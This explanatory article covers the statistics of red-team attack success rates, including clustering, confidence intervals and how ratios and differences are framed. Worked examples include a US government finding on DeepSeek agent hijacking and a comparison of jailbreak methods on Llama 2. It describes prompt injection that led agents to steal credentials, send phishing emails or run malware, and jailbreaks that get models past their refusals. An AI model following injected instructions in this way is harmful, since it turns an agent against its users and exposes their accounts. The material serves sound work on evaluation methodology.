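# Reporting attack success rates: grouped prompts, ratios and uncertainty

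## Attack success rates and the statistics needed to read them

Red teaming, in artificial intelligence, is the practice of deliberately attacking a system to find out what harmful behaviour an adversary could get from it. The usual target is a large language model, a program that generates text in reply to a written prompt. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for help with fraud, and a prompt that gets round the refusal is called a jailbreak. Red teams have traditionally reported examples of what went wrong, but increasingly they also report the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of attacks that a judge counts as successful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that researchers now routinely use these rates to claim that one system is safer than another, that a safeguard works, or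 that one attack method outperforms others.

An ASR is simple to calculate but harder to interpret, because attacks come in groups of similar prompts. Fifty attacks may be five rewordings of each of ten requests. If one rewording succeeds, another probably will too, so the fifty results can contain much less information than fifty independent results would. How much less depends on how the red team assembled its data.

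### How a red-team data set is built

Measuring an attack success rate starts with a list of base prompts, which are plain harmful requests sorted into categories of harm. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) built *SORRY-Bench* from ten base prompts for each of 44 categories, 440 in all. They kept the categories equal in size because an average over an uneven list mostly reflects the largest categories. In the ten earlier data sets they examined, requests about self-harm were roughly a third as common as requests about fraud. They then rewrote every base prompt in 20 ways, from slang and misspelling to translation, which gave 8,800 further prompts. A technique is a way of rewriting or delivering a base prompt so that the system complies.

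The red team sends each prompt to the system once or several times. Repetition matters because language models generate text partly at random, so the system may refuse a prompt on one attempt and answer it fully on the next. A judge then marks each response 1 if the attack succeeded or 0 if it failed. The judge may be a person, a rule that looks for certain words, or another language model.

An attack success rate depends on what the judge counts as a success. Xie and colleagues count any response with substantial content that directly helps with the request, even if it begins with a disclaimer. They count a response that opens with "Sure" but offers nothing useful as a refusal. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026), a red-team study of models that handle both images and text, had raters score responses on a harmfulness scale and counted every score above 1 as a success. Judges also make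 mistakes, which can raise or lower the rate no matter how many prompts the test contains.

The result is a table of zeros and ones. An invented example, with one attempt per cell:

| Category | Base prompt | Technique A | Technique B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fraud | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Weapons | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Weapons | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Four of the eight attacks succeeded, an ASR of 50%. But the model answered three of the four base prompts under at least one of the two techniques, and that 75% is also commonly called an ASR. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that, despite the name, published rates reflect the share of attack *goals* achieved, and that studies differ in how they use single attempts to decide whether a goal was achieved. A rate that counts a goal as achieved after at least one success in many tries will be higher than the rate for a single try.

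So reports of attack success rates need to state the denominator, and often they don't. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the example of the model card (the technical document published with a model) for Anthropic's language model Claude 2. The card reports harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts, or 1.2%. The testers drew five responses per prompt, 1,640 in total, so the 1.2% is a rate per prompt. Users receive individual responses, but readers can't calculate the rate per response because the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses.

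### Nested and crossed groups

The table above contains two sorts of grouping, which a small diagram in words can separate:

- **Nested:** category → base prompt → repeated attempts
- **Crossed:** every base prompt × every technique

Each base prompt belongs to one category, but the red team applies each technique across categories, including fraud and weapons. In the table, each result resembles others in its row because they share a base prompt, and others in its column because they share a technique.

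Large evaluations usually have crossed groupings. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a jailbreak test from the industry consortium MLCommons that applies twelve attacks to 24 base prompts in each of 11 categories. It calls harms and attacks "orthogonal" dimensions, meaning that they are crossed. Systems are typically crossed with prompts too, because every system faces the same list. Raters are sometimes crossed with prompts as well, and *Same Model, Different Weakness* treats its 363 prompts and 18 raters this way.

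When human attackers invent their own prompts, the attempts are nested within each attacker, and each attempt may depend on how the last one went. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred probes, adapting each to the previous reply, has run one trial, not a hundred. A second trial would require a different attacker, with nothing carried over from the first.

### Estimates and their precision

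Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a team that tests two jailbreaking methods on one system and gets success rates of 65% and 40%. The first method had the higher rate in this test, but calling it the better method is a claim about attacks the team did not run. For that claim, the 65% is only an estimate, and the quantity it is meant to estimate is called the estimand. To state an estimand, a red team has to specify what counts as success, which population of harmful goals it means, and under what conditions the attacker works, including how many tries each goal gets.

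An estimate would differ with another draw of prompts or another run of the system. The standard error measures this variation as the standard deviation, or typical spread, of the estimate over imagined repetitions of the test. For a rate p from n independent results, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 3 successes in 50, p is 0.06 and the standard error is 0.034, or 3.4 percentage points.

A confidence interval turns the estimate and its standard error into a range. The usual 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends it for language-model tests with many questions. If one repeated the test many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The 95% is not the probability that a particular interval contains the true value, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer,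 Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) describes this confusion as common.

For 3 successes in 50 attempts, the usual interval runs from −0.6% to 12.6%, even though a success rate can't be negative. With no successes, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval of no width, which wrongly implies certainty that attacks never succeed. Bowyer and colleagues simulated test results with known success rates to check how often the usual interval contains the true rate. Even with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, and intervals from smaller tests contained it less often.

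Among the alternatives they recommend is an interval that Edwin Wilson published in 1927. The usual method computes the standard error at the observed rate. Wilson's method goes through the candidate true rates one by one and keeps each candidate P for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error computed at P. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a page in the statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the solution, in which z is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

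(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 3 successes in 50, the first two terms add up to 0.0984, the part after the ± sign is 0.0762, and the denominator is 1.0768. The limits are therefore 0.0222/1.0768 and 0.1746/1.0768, or 2.1% and 16.2%. Wilson limits can never fall below zero, and here they reach about 4 percentage points below the observed 6% and about 10 above it. This asymmetry is reasonable because a low rate has more room above it than below.

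### What clustering does to the error bar

Wilson's interval repairs the arithmetic for small samples, but it still presumes 50 independent results. When results come in clusters, two further quantities come in. The intra-cluster correlation (ICC) is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters:

ICC = between-cluster variance / (between-cluster variance + within-cluster variance)

It is 0 when results from the same cluster are no more alike than results from different ones, and 1 when all members of a cluster come out the same. The design effect is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an average. For clusters of equal size m, it is

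design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Suppose the 50 attacks were five rewordings of each of ten base prompts, with an ICC of 0.25. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2, so the 50 results give about as much information as 25 independent ones, and the standard error grows by a factor of √2, from 3.4 to 4.7 points. If the ICC were 1, they would give exactly as much information as ten independent results, one for each base prompt.

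To account for this in Wilson's interval, the Statistics Canada article *A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples* solves the same equation with an adjusted sample size in place of n. An adjusted size of 25 gives an interval from 1.4% to 22.3%, compared with 2.1% to 16.2% before the adjustment. Kaur warns that this kind of substitution is only a first approximation and prefers methods that model the dependence directly. According to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, if clusters differ in size, m can be the average size, or the largest for a cautious answer.

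The same guide reports that most ICCs in practice lie between 0 and 0.20. ICCs in language-model tests can be much higher. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured an ICC of about 0.74 for school mathematics questions that share a template and differ only in details, and about 0.04 for programming tasks from the same software repository. Qiu also drew many tests of 100 mathematics problems each. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. Ordinary 95% intervals, which did not account for the templates, contained the true score in 99% of the tests with 100 templates and 51% of the tests with ten.

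With an ICC of 0.74 and m = 10, the simple formula predicts that the spread will grow by a factor of 2.8, but it grew by about 3.5. Qiu attributes the difference to the comparison test, which drew 100 templates, a large part of those available, and so produced unusually stable scores. The formula is useful mainly for estimating the rough size of the problem.

Neither of Qiu's figures comes from a red team. Rewordings of one harmful request look more like variants of a template than like tasks from a repository, which suggests a high ICC, but this is a guess until someone measures the ICC on the attacks in question.

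Clustering affects some comparisons more than others. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, gave four models 120 prompts, five times each. The ICC within prompts was 0.258, so with 20 answers per prompt the design effect was 5.90, and the 2,400 answers carried about as much information as 407 independent ones. This correction is right for comparing groups of prompts but wrong for comparing the models, because all four received the same prompts. A prompt that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the others, so its difficulty largely cancels when one model's rate is subtracted from another's, which can narrow the error bar on the difference. Miller recommends taking the difference prompt by prompt for the same reason.

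### Comparing two rates

The gap between two rates can be expressed in at least three ways. Across all systems and attacks in the MLCommons test, Maple and colleagues found unsafe responses to 11.08% of prompts without an attack and 18.65% with one.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | 18.65% − 11.08% | 7.57 percentage points |
| Risk ratio | 18.65 / 11.08 | 1.68 |
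| Odds ratio | (18.65 / 81.35) / (11.08 / 88.92) | 1.84 |

Maple and colleagues call the risk difference the Resilience Gap. It directly gives the number of additional events, here about 76 unsafe responses per thousand prompts. The risk ratio does not give this number. A rise from 0.1% to 0.2% and a rise from 40% to 80% both have a risk ratio of 2, but the first adds one success per thousand attempts and the second adds 400.

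The risk ratio also depends on which outcome one counts. In the same data, the attacks raised the rate of unsafe responses by 68% in relative terms and lowered the rate of safe responses by about 9%, from 88.92% to 81.35% (a ratio of 0.91).

The odds ratio does not have this defect, since swapping the outcomes only turns 1.84 into 1/1.84. It matters here chiefly because the standard regression models for yes-or-no outcomes produce odds ratios. The odds ratio nearly equals the risk ratio when successes are rare, but the two differ more as rates rise. When a rate goes from 40% to 80%, for example, the risk ratio is 2 and the odds ratio is 6, so a reader who takes the odds ratio to mean "six times as likely" overstates the risk ratio by a factor of three.

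### These prompts, or prompts like them

With any of these formulas, the red team must decide whether its result concerns only the prompts and techniques in the test or a wider population that they represent, because the width of the error bar depends on that choice. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the agency's 2026 guidance on evaluation statistics, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance across all similar questions. The average score can be the same for both while the uncertainty differs, so two models may differ significantly on the fixed questions but not in the wider population.

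Suppose 3 of 50 unrelated base prompts succeed, and the red team runs all 50 a thousand more times. If the same three succeed every time and the other 47 never do, the success rate on *these* prompts is 6%, with practically no uncertainty left. But the red team has learned almost nothing new about other prompts of the same kind. It still has a sample of 50, of which three work, so the Wilson interval from 2.1% to 16.2% still applies. If instead every prompt succeeds on a random 6% of attempts, each repetition helps narrow the error bars both for these prompts and for others of the same kind.

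Real data lie somewhere in between. Miller splits the variance of an estimated rate, for n independent prompts with K attempts at each, into two parts:

variance = (variance between prompts + average variance within a prompt / K) / n

More attempts per prompt reduce only the second part of the variance. If the red team's claim covers only the prompts it used, the first part doesn't apply, and enough attempts can make the error bar as short as desired. If the claim extends to similar prompts, the first part shrinks only when the red team writes more of them. Miller works out a case in which the prompts' success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. In that case, more attempts can remove at most two-thirds of the variance that a single attempt per prompt would give.

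The same issue arises with techniques, since a red team may have hundreds of base prompts but only ten techniques. If the true success rates of techniques vary with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the ten are meant to represent the techniques that attackers will use next year, the choice of those ten contributes 15/√10, or 4.7 points, to the standard error. Adding base prompts does not reduce this component. It is zero if the claim covers only those ten techniques.

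Differences between categories cause sampling error only when chance decides which categories a test includes. Qiu ran an experiment on this, again with mathematics problems, which were divided into 35 groups by subject and difficulty. When each test drew its problems from only 12 of the groups, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score 58% of the time. When every test kept the same mix of groups, the intervals contained it 99% of the time, even though the groups differed just as much. By the same reasoning, differences between the 44 categories of SORRY-Bench add no sampling error to an average over those 44, but they do add it if the 44 are supposed to represent harmful requests in general.

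A red team's prompts are a sample only in a loose sense. Miller acknowledges that the population of questions is hypothetical and unseen, and red teams write their prompts or collect them from earlier data sets instead of drawing them at random. Maple and colleagues took their attacks from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, and aimed to cover the main types of attack but not every variant. An interval for the wider population therefore depends on the chosen prompts and techniques resembling the rest as a random draw would. Kaur points out that if the prompts a system receives in use are of a kind that the test hardly covers, even a test with no successful attacks puts no upper limit on the rate of harm in use. A wider error bar does not solve this problem, so the red team has to argue, from how it chose its prompts, that they resemble the ones the system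 will receive.

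## The US government's finding that DeepSeek agents were 12 times more likely to be hijacked

On 30 September 2025 the US government published a comparison of American AI models with those of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models anyone can download. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office within NIST, tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). Most of the 19 benchmarks measured the models' performance, but two of the main findings were about attacks.

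One of these was about agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as an email account or a web browser. CAISI defines agent hijacking as an attack that plants malicious instructions in data an agent may read, to try to divert it into harmful actions. According to NIST's press release, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents based on R1-0528 were on average "12 times more likely" to follow such instructions than the American "frontier models" in the evaluation. NIST describes R1-0528 as DeepSeek's most secure model.

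CAISI also found that when it used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

The release gives both jailbreak rates, so readers can compare them in any way, but it gives only the ratio for hijacking, without the underlying rates, the number of tests or any error bars. It also doesn't explain what CAISI averaged.

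### The rates behind the ratio

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a study of how attackers might compromise agents, cites the missing rates from CAISI's full report. CAISI derived its tests from AgentDojo, an open-source framework from researchers at ETH Zurich. CAISI explains that AgentDojo simulates four settings, such as a bank and a travel service, and that its basic unit is the hijacking scenario. In each scenario, the agent receives a legitimate task, encounters the attacker's instructions while working on it, and counts as hijacked if it follows them. The rates below are for three attacker goals, and the ratios and averages are calculated from those rates.

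| Attacker's goal | R1-0528 | GPT-5 and Opus 4, average | gpt-oss | Ratio to GPT-5 and Opus 4 | Ratio to gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal credentials | 37% | 4% | 27% | 9.3 | 1.4 |
| Send phishing emails | 48% | 3% | 48% | 16.0 | 1.0 |
| Download or run malware | 49% | 4% | 28% | 12.3 | 1.8 |
| Average rate | 44.7% | 3.7% | 34.3% | 12.2 | 1.3 |

R1-0528 followed the attacker in about 45% of runs, while the two American models did so in about 4%. The ratio of 12 therefore reflects a large absolute difference in risk, of 41 percentage points.

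The last column gives the headline less support. NIST's word "frontier" evidently excludes gpt-oss, which was only somewhat harder to hijack than R1-0528 and no harder when the goal was phishing. If gpt-oss had counted equally with GPT-5 and Opus 4, the American average would have been 13.9% and the ratio 3.2. Comparing DeepSeek with the strongest American models is reasonable, but an organisation that wants to run a model on its own computers can't choose GPT-5 or Opus 4. It can download gpt-oss or the DeepSeek models, so 1.3 is the more useful ratio for it.

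In other tests, too, the ratio depends on which model DeepSeek is compared with. In a hijacking competition that Ahmad, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) describe, attacks succeeded 5.4% of the time against DeepSeek V3.1. Against two American models, GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, they succeeded 2.0% and 8.5% of the time. The rate for V3.1 was therefore 2.7 times the rate for GPT-5 but lower than the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

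CAISI's rates count attempted malicious actions, including those that the tools prevented the agent from completing, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. The 49% for malware is therefore not the share of runs in which malware ran. Counting attempts makes sense if the aim is to measure the model's own susceptibility, since completion also depends on the software around it. The attacks were not adaptive (nobody adjusted them in response to each model's defences), so a determined attacker might do better against any of these models.

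The phrase "12 times more likely" is slightly ambiguous. Read literally, it means 13 times as likely, just as "50% more" means 1.5 times as much. The rates show that NIST meant 12 times as likely, which is how most people read the phrase.

### How others repeated the ratio

News reports were more likely to include the ratio than the rates. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* gave the ratio with NIST's qualifications, "on average" and "most secure model", but left out the rates. It also quoted a congressman who hoped the evaluation would build support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices.

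Other accounts omitted the qualifications. The trade publication MeriTalk applied the 12-times figure to DeepSeek's "most current" model, although NIST had reported it for R1-0528 and V3.1 was newer. MeriTalk also left out "frontier" and compared that model with "evaluated U.S. models", which would include gpt-oss. It did quote CAISI's caution that the measurements have known methodological limitations.

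MeriTalk also misreported a price comparison. NIST had reported that one American model cost 35% less to use than the best DeepSeek model, but MeriTalk wrote that DeepSeek cost 35% more. The difference in dollars is the same in either direction, but it is a larger percentage of the lower price. If the American model costs 65% as much as the DeepSeek model, the DeepSeek model costs 1/0.65, or about 1.54, times as much as the American one, which is 54% more.

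*Red Lines* (2026), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), stated that "DeepSeek-based agents are 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions" than American ones. The claim no longer specified that the figure was an average, which DeepSeek model it applied to, or that the comparison was restricted to frontier models. The same page argues for understanding the risks of Chinese AI "in absolute terms", by which CNAS means what Chinese systems can do, regardless of whether American systems do it better. For hijacking, the absolute figure would have been 45%.

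Some reporters gave rates. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, wrote that the DeepSeek model tried to steal two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for American models. This matches the first row of the table. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* gave a rate of 48% for phishing emails, compared with 0% for the leading American model. It attributed the 48% to V3.1, but the table lists it under R1-0528. The 0% is compatible with the table, because the 3% average for GPT-5 and Opus 4 could come from 0% for one and about 6% for the other.

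CAISI has since moved towards rates, reporting hijacking as success rates with standard errors in its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The 12-times figure also describes models from 2025, and DeepSeek's models have changed since then. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the company's latest model has stronger safety controls than earlier ones, although it would still follow deceptive instructions during long tasks.

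### Four ways to state the jailbreak result

NIST published both jailbreak rates, so we can use the same result to compare the usual measures. "Refusals" here means all requests the model did not respond to.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | 94 / 8 | 11.8 |
| Risk difference | 94 − 8 | 86 percentage points |
| Ratio of refusals | 92 / 6 | 15.3 |
| Odds ratio | (94 / 6) / (8 / 92) | 180 |

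All four are correct. A writer could report that R1-0528 was 12 times as likely to comply, that the American models were 15 times as likely to refuse, or that the odds of compliance were 180 times as high. Most readers would find the last claim far more alarming than the first.

The odds ratio is also sensitive to rounding here. NIST rounded its rates to whole percentages, so the 94% could be anything from 93.5% to 94.5% and the 8% anything from 7.5% to 8.5%. Across those ranges, the risk difference varies only from 85 to 87 percentage points and the risk ratio from 11.0 to 12.6, but the odds ratio varies from about 155 to 212. R1-0528 refused so rarely that a change of half a percentage point greatly alters the odds.

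The jailbreak and hijacking ratios are nearly the same, at 11.8 and 12.2, but the differences between the rates are 86 and 41 percentage points. R1-0528 complied with almost every jailbroken request but was hijacked in fewer than half of the attempts. The ratios are similar only because the American models were also about twice as vulnerable to the jailbreak as to hijacking.

Ticong reports the jailbreak results as ranges of 95 to 100% for DeepSeek and 5 to 12% for American models. The 94% falls outside the first range, so these ranges must cover a different selection of models or requests. Depending on which ends of the ranges are compared, the ratio varies from about 8 to 20, while the difference stays between 83 and 95 points.

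### Averaging ratios

"On average, 12 times" could describe two different calculations. CAISI may have averaged the hijacking rates over the three goals and then divided, which gives 44.7/3.7, or 12.2. Or it may have divided first and then averaged the three ratios, which gives (9.25 + 16 + 12.25)/3, or 12.5. The available rates are too rounded to show which calculation it used. With rounding alone, the ratio of averages could be anywhere from 10.6 to 14.3.

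The two calculations differ in how they weight the goals. If a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the rates for R1-0528 and b₁, b₂ and b₃ those for the American models, then

(a₁ + a₂ + a₃) / (b₁ + b₂ + b₃) = Σ (bᵢ / Σb) × (aᵢ / bᵢ)

The ratio of averages is a weighted average of the three ratios, with each goal weighted by its American rate. The plain average of ratios weights every goal equally, so a goal with a tiny American rate can dominate it. The choice between them made little difference for CAISI because the American rates were similar, at 4%, 3% and 4%. The next table varies only the American rate for phishing.

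| American phishing rate | Phishing ratio | Average of the three ratios | Ratio of averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (actual) | 16 | 12.5 | 12.2 |
| 1% | 48 | 23.2 | 14.9 |
| 0.1% | 480 | 167.2 | 16.5 |
| 0% | undefined | undefined | 16.8 |

Between the first row and the third, the American models improve by 2.9 points on one of the three goals. This raises the average of ratios from 12.5 to 167, but the ratio of averages rises only to 16.5. If the American rate on that goal falls to zero, the average of ratios is undefined. A geometric mean, here the cube root of the product of the three ratios, is less sensitive to one extreme value, but it is also undefined in that case.

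Risk differences don't have this problem. The average of the three differences always equals the difference between the two average rates, and in this table the difference changes only from 41 to 42 points.

The same choice arises when averaging over models. If Daily Security Review is right that one American model sent no phishing emails, then the phishing ratio against that model is undefined, and CAISI could calculate a ratio of 16 only because it pooled that model with another.

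### An interval for a ratio

A ratio needs an error bar, as a rate does, and often a much wider one. The usual method calculates it from the logarithm of the ratio. A ratio can't fall below zero but can rise without limit, so its sampling distribution has a long upper tail, and taking the logarithm makes the distribution more symmetrical. The logarithm of a ratio is also the difference between two logarithms.

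The standard error of ln p is approximately the standard error of p divided by p. For a successes in n₁ attempts this comes to √(1/a − 1/n₁). If the other group had b successes in n₂ independent attempts, the two variances add, and the 95% interval for the logarithm of the risk ratio is

ln(ratio) ± 1.96 × √(1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/b − 1/n₂)

The last step is to convert both limits back from logarithms.

In an invented test, attacks succeed 12 times in 100 against one system and once in 100 against another. The ratio is 12 and its logarithm is 2.485. The standard error is √(1/12 − 1/100 + 1/1 − 1/100), or 1.031. The limits on the logarithmic scale are therefore 0.464 and 4.506, and the interval for the ratio runs from 1.6 to 91.

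The difference is 11 percentage points. Its standard error is √(0.12 × 0.88/100 + 0.01 × 0.99/100), or 3.4 points, which gives an interval from about 4 to 18 points. This formula is doubtful when one group has only a single success. Robert Newcombe's alternative, which combines the Wilson intervals for the two rates, gives a similar interval of 4.3 to 18.9 points.

Nearly all the uncertainty in the ratio comes from having only one successful attack against the safer system. A second success would have halved the ratio from 12 to 6, but reduced the difference only from 11 percentage points to 10.

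NIST's release doesn't give the counts needed to calculate the precision of CAISI's ratio. Suppose, though, that R1-0528 and the American models as a group each had 300 independent runs, 100 for each goal. The rates would then correspond to 134 and 11 successful attacks, with an interval from 6.7 to 22 for the ratio and from 35 to 47 percentage points for the difference. About 95% of the variance of the log ratio would come from the 11 successes against the American models, so more tests of R1-0528 would hardly narrow the ratio's interval.

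Runs that share a simulated bank or planted text are unlikely to be independent. If clustering tripled both variances, the interval for the ratio would widen to 4.4 to 34, and the interval for the difference would widen to 31 to 51 percentage points. Comparing the models scenario by scenario could recover some of the lost precision, provided they faced the same scenarios. Under any of these assumptions, R1-0528 was much easier to hijack than GPT-5 and Opus 4, but the ratio of 12 is much less certain.

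The logarithmic formula fails when one group has no successes, because it would require dividing by zero. A common fix is to add half a success and half a failure to each group. For 48 successes in 100 against none in 100, this gives a ratio of 48.5/0.5, or 97, with an interval from about 6 to 1,550. For 480 in 1,000 against none in 1,000, the observed rates are the same but the ratio is 961. The estimate mostly reflects the size of the test and the arbitrary choice of one half.

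When one rate is zero, it is better to give both rates and their difference. Newcombe's method for the difference needs no correction for a zero count. For 48 in 100 against 0 in 100, it gives an interval from 38 to 58 percentage points.

### What medicine has learned about framing

Medical researchers have studied for decades how people react to relative and absolute statements of the same risk. *Using alternative statistical formats for presenting risks and risk reductions* (Akl et al., 2011) reviewed 35 such studies for Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical evidence. In these studies, health professionals and members of the public judged the same effect in different formats, such as "halves the risk" and "lowers the risk from 2% to 1%".

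People understood relative and absolute reductions about equally well, but they perceived relative reductions as larger, by 0.41 standard deviations, and found them more persuasive, by 0.66 standard deviations. The result for persuasiveness is more certain, because the confidence interval for perceived size reached almost to zero.

The review gives some reason to expect that "12 times" made a stronger impression on readers of NIST's release than "45% against 4%" would have. But none of its studies had policymakers as participants, and the review doesn't show which format leads to better decisions, since people can be more persuaded without being misled.

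A well-known example of harm from reporting a relative risk is the British contraceptive pill scare of October 1995. The UK's Committee on Safety of Medicines warned that newer, "third-generation" pills doubled the risk of dangerous blood clots. *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics* (Gigerenzer et al., 2007) reports that the risk had risen from about 1 in 7,000 women to 2 in 7,000. Many women stopped taking the pill, even though pregnancy carries a higher risk of clots than the pills did, and an estimated 13,000 additional abortions followed in England and Wales the next year.

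The episode doesn't isolate the effect of wording, because the committee also sent its warning urgently to doctors and pharmacists, and the news media took it up. Nobody knows how women would have reacted to "one extra case in 7,000". The comparison with DeepSeek is also imperfect, because the absolute difference in the DeepSeek result was large. The episode is closer to a red-team result in which a success rate rises from 0.01% to 0.02%.

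CONSORT, the standard that medical journals use for reports of randomised trials, recommends giving both absolute and relative effects for yes-or-no outcomes. The press release could have given both for the hijacking result by adding one clause.

### When a ratio is the better summary

One good reason to publish ratios is that they may carry over better than differences from one setting to another. CAISI's attacks came from a test suite, and the attacks that agents meet in ordinary use may be much weaker. Suppose those attacks succeed against the American models only 0.1% of the time. Adding the difference of 41 points would predict that R1-0528 fails in about 41% of runs, which nobody would expect. Multiplying by the ratio of 12 gives 1.2%, which is at least plausible.

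Some evidence from medicine supports this. Deeks (2002) studied how to summarise clinical trials with yes-or-no outcomes and found that relative measures were on average more consistent across trials than risk differences. CAISI's three goals are too few to show whether the same holds for attacks on AI systems. Across those three, the differences were steadier, at 33, 45 and 45 percentage points, while the ratios ranged from 9 to 16.

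A risk ratio also can't stay constant as attacks get stronger, because no success rate exceeds 100%. If a better attack hijacked the American models 40% of the time, R1-0528 could be at most 2.5 times as vulnerable. The odds ratio has no such ceiling, which makes it convenient for regression models. CAISI's average rates give an odds ratio of 21. If that ratio stayed the same when the American rate was 40%, the rate for R1-0528 would be about 93%. But odds ratios are harder to interpret, and their size depends on whether they compare results for the same prompt or averages over all prompts.

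Ratios are also useful for rare events. If attackers hijacked one agent in 0.001% of runs and another in 0.012%, the difference would be 0.011 percentage points, which would round to zero in many tables. The ratio shows that the second agent was hijacked 12 times as often. For a company that expects 100 million runs a year under attack, the same difference means 11,000 additional hijackings, and whether that is acceptable depends on how much damage each one does.

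## Two attack methods compared after different numbers of tries

Dividing one attack success rate by another makes sense only if both rates measure the same thing. In a position paper for NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, Chouldechova and colleagues argued that published rates often don't. Their main example is a 2023 study by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, who compared two ways of jailbreaking Llama 2 13B Chat, an early open model from Meta. Huang's team concluded that their own method, Generation Exploitation, was more effective because it had a success rate of 0.89, compared with 0.31 for an established method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). Llama 2 is now an old model, but the problem with the comparison would be the same for any model.

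### One response against 392

GCG alters the text of a harmful request over 500 steps. After the last step, Huang and colleagues drew one response from the model and judged whether the attack had succeeded. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how random the model's output is. They drew eight responses under each of 49 settings, for a total of 392 per request. They then used a scoring model to select the most promising response and judged only that one.

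The two rates therefore estimate different quantities. For a harmful request drawn at random, let J(R) be 1 if the judge counts response R as a success and 0 if not. In slightly simplified notation, the two estimands are

α(GCG) = Pr[ J(R) = 1 ]

α(GE) = Pr[ max J(Rₛₖ) = 1 ], with the maximum taken over settings s = 1, …, 49 and responses k = 1, …, 8

The first formula gives a one-shot rate, the chance that a single response succeeds. The second gives an at-least-once rate, the chance that at least one of 392 responses succeeds, because the maximum of a list of zeros and ones is 1 if the list contains any 1. The second formula assumes that the judge sees all 392 responses. In experiments by Chouldechova and colleagues, having a scoring model choose one response before judging lowered the rate only modestly.

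They liken this to a medical trial that compares survival after two years on one treatment with survival after three years on another. Neither a larger trial nor an error bar would fix that comparison.

### How the chance of success grows with the number of tries

Suppose each try at a request succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent. One try fails with probability 1 − p, and K tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. In every other case at least one try succeeds, so

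at-least-once rate = 1 − (1 − p)^K

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) give an example with p = 1%, where the rate reaches about 60% after 90 tries. After 392 tries it is 98%. While K × p is small, the rate is close to K × p, so ten tries at p = 0.1% give a rate of about 1%. Growth slows as the rate approaches 100%.

If all requests were equally vulnerable, a 0.56% success rate on a single try would produce an 89% success rate after 392 tries. The published figures therefore do not show which method was better on a single try.

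Some researchers instead count an attack as successful only if it works repeatedly. *The Great Pretender* (2026) warns that the resulting success rate can drop sharply as the number of required checks rises from one to ten, even though the attack hasn't changed. The probability that all K tries succeed is p^K. For p = 50% and ten tries, this rule gives 0.1%, while the at-least-once rule gives 99.9%.

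### Rerunning the experiment

To separate the effect of the settings from the effect of repetition, Chouldechova and colleagues reran the Generation Exploitation experiment with the same 100 requests. They drew 49 responses to each request under each of the 49 settings, for a total of about 240,000 responses per model.

For Llama 2 13B Chat, the one-shot rate stayed near 0.2 under all but the most random settings, while the at-least-once rate over 49 tries rose as the settings became more random. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it for others from practically zero to slightly above zero. These changes roughly cancelled in the one-shot rate, but over 49 tries, even a slight chance per try makes at least one success much more likely.

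A one-shot rate of 0.2 would put Generation Exploitation behind GCG's 0.31. The two figures come from separate experiments, so this is only weak evidence that the ranking would reverse in a matched test. The settings themselves also had some effect on the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, whose one-shot rate rose more clearly with randomness.

The same problem affects comparisons between an attack and no attack. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a large study that gave 17 jailbreaking methods about 50 tries per request but each unaltered request only one. They sent that study's 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with highly random sampling, and got an at-least-once rate of 0.83. The best method in the original study reached 0.88, and many others were below 0.6. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but much of the apparent effect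 of jailbreaking could have come from asking 50 times.

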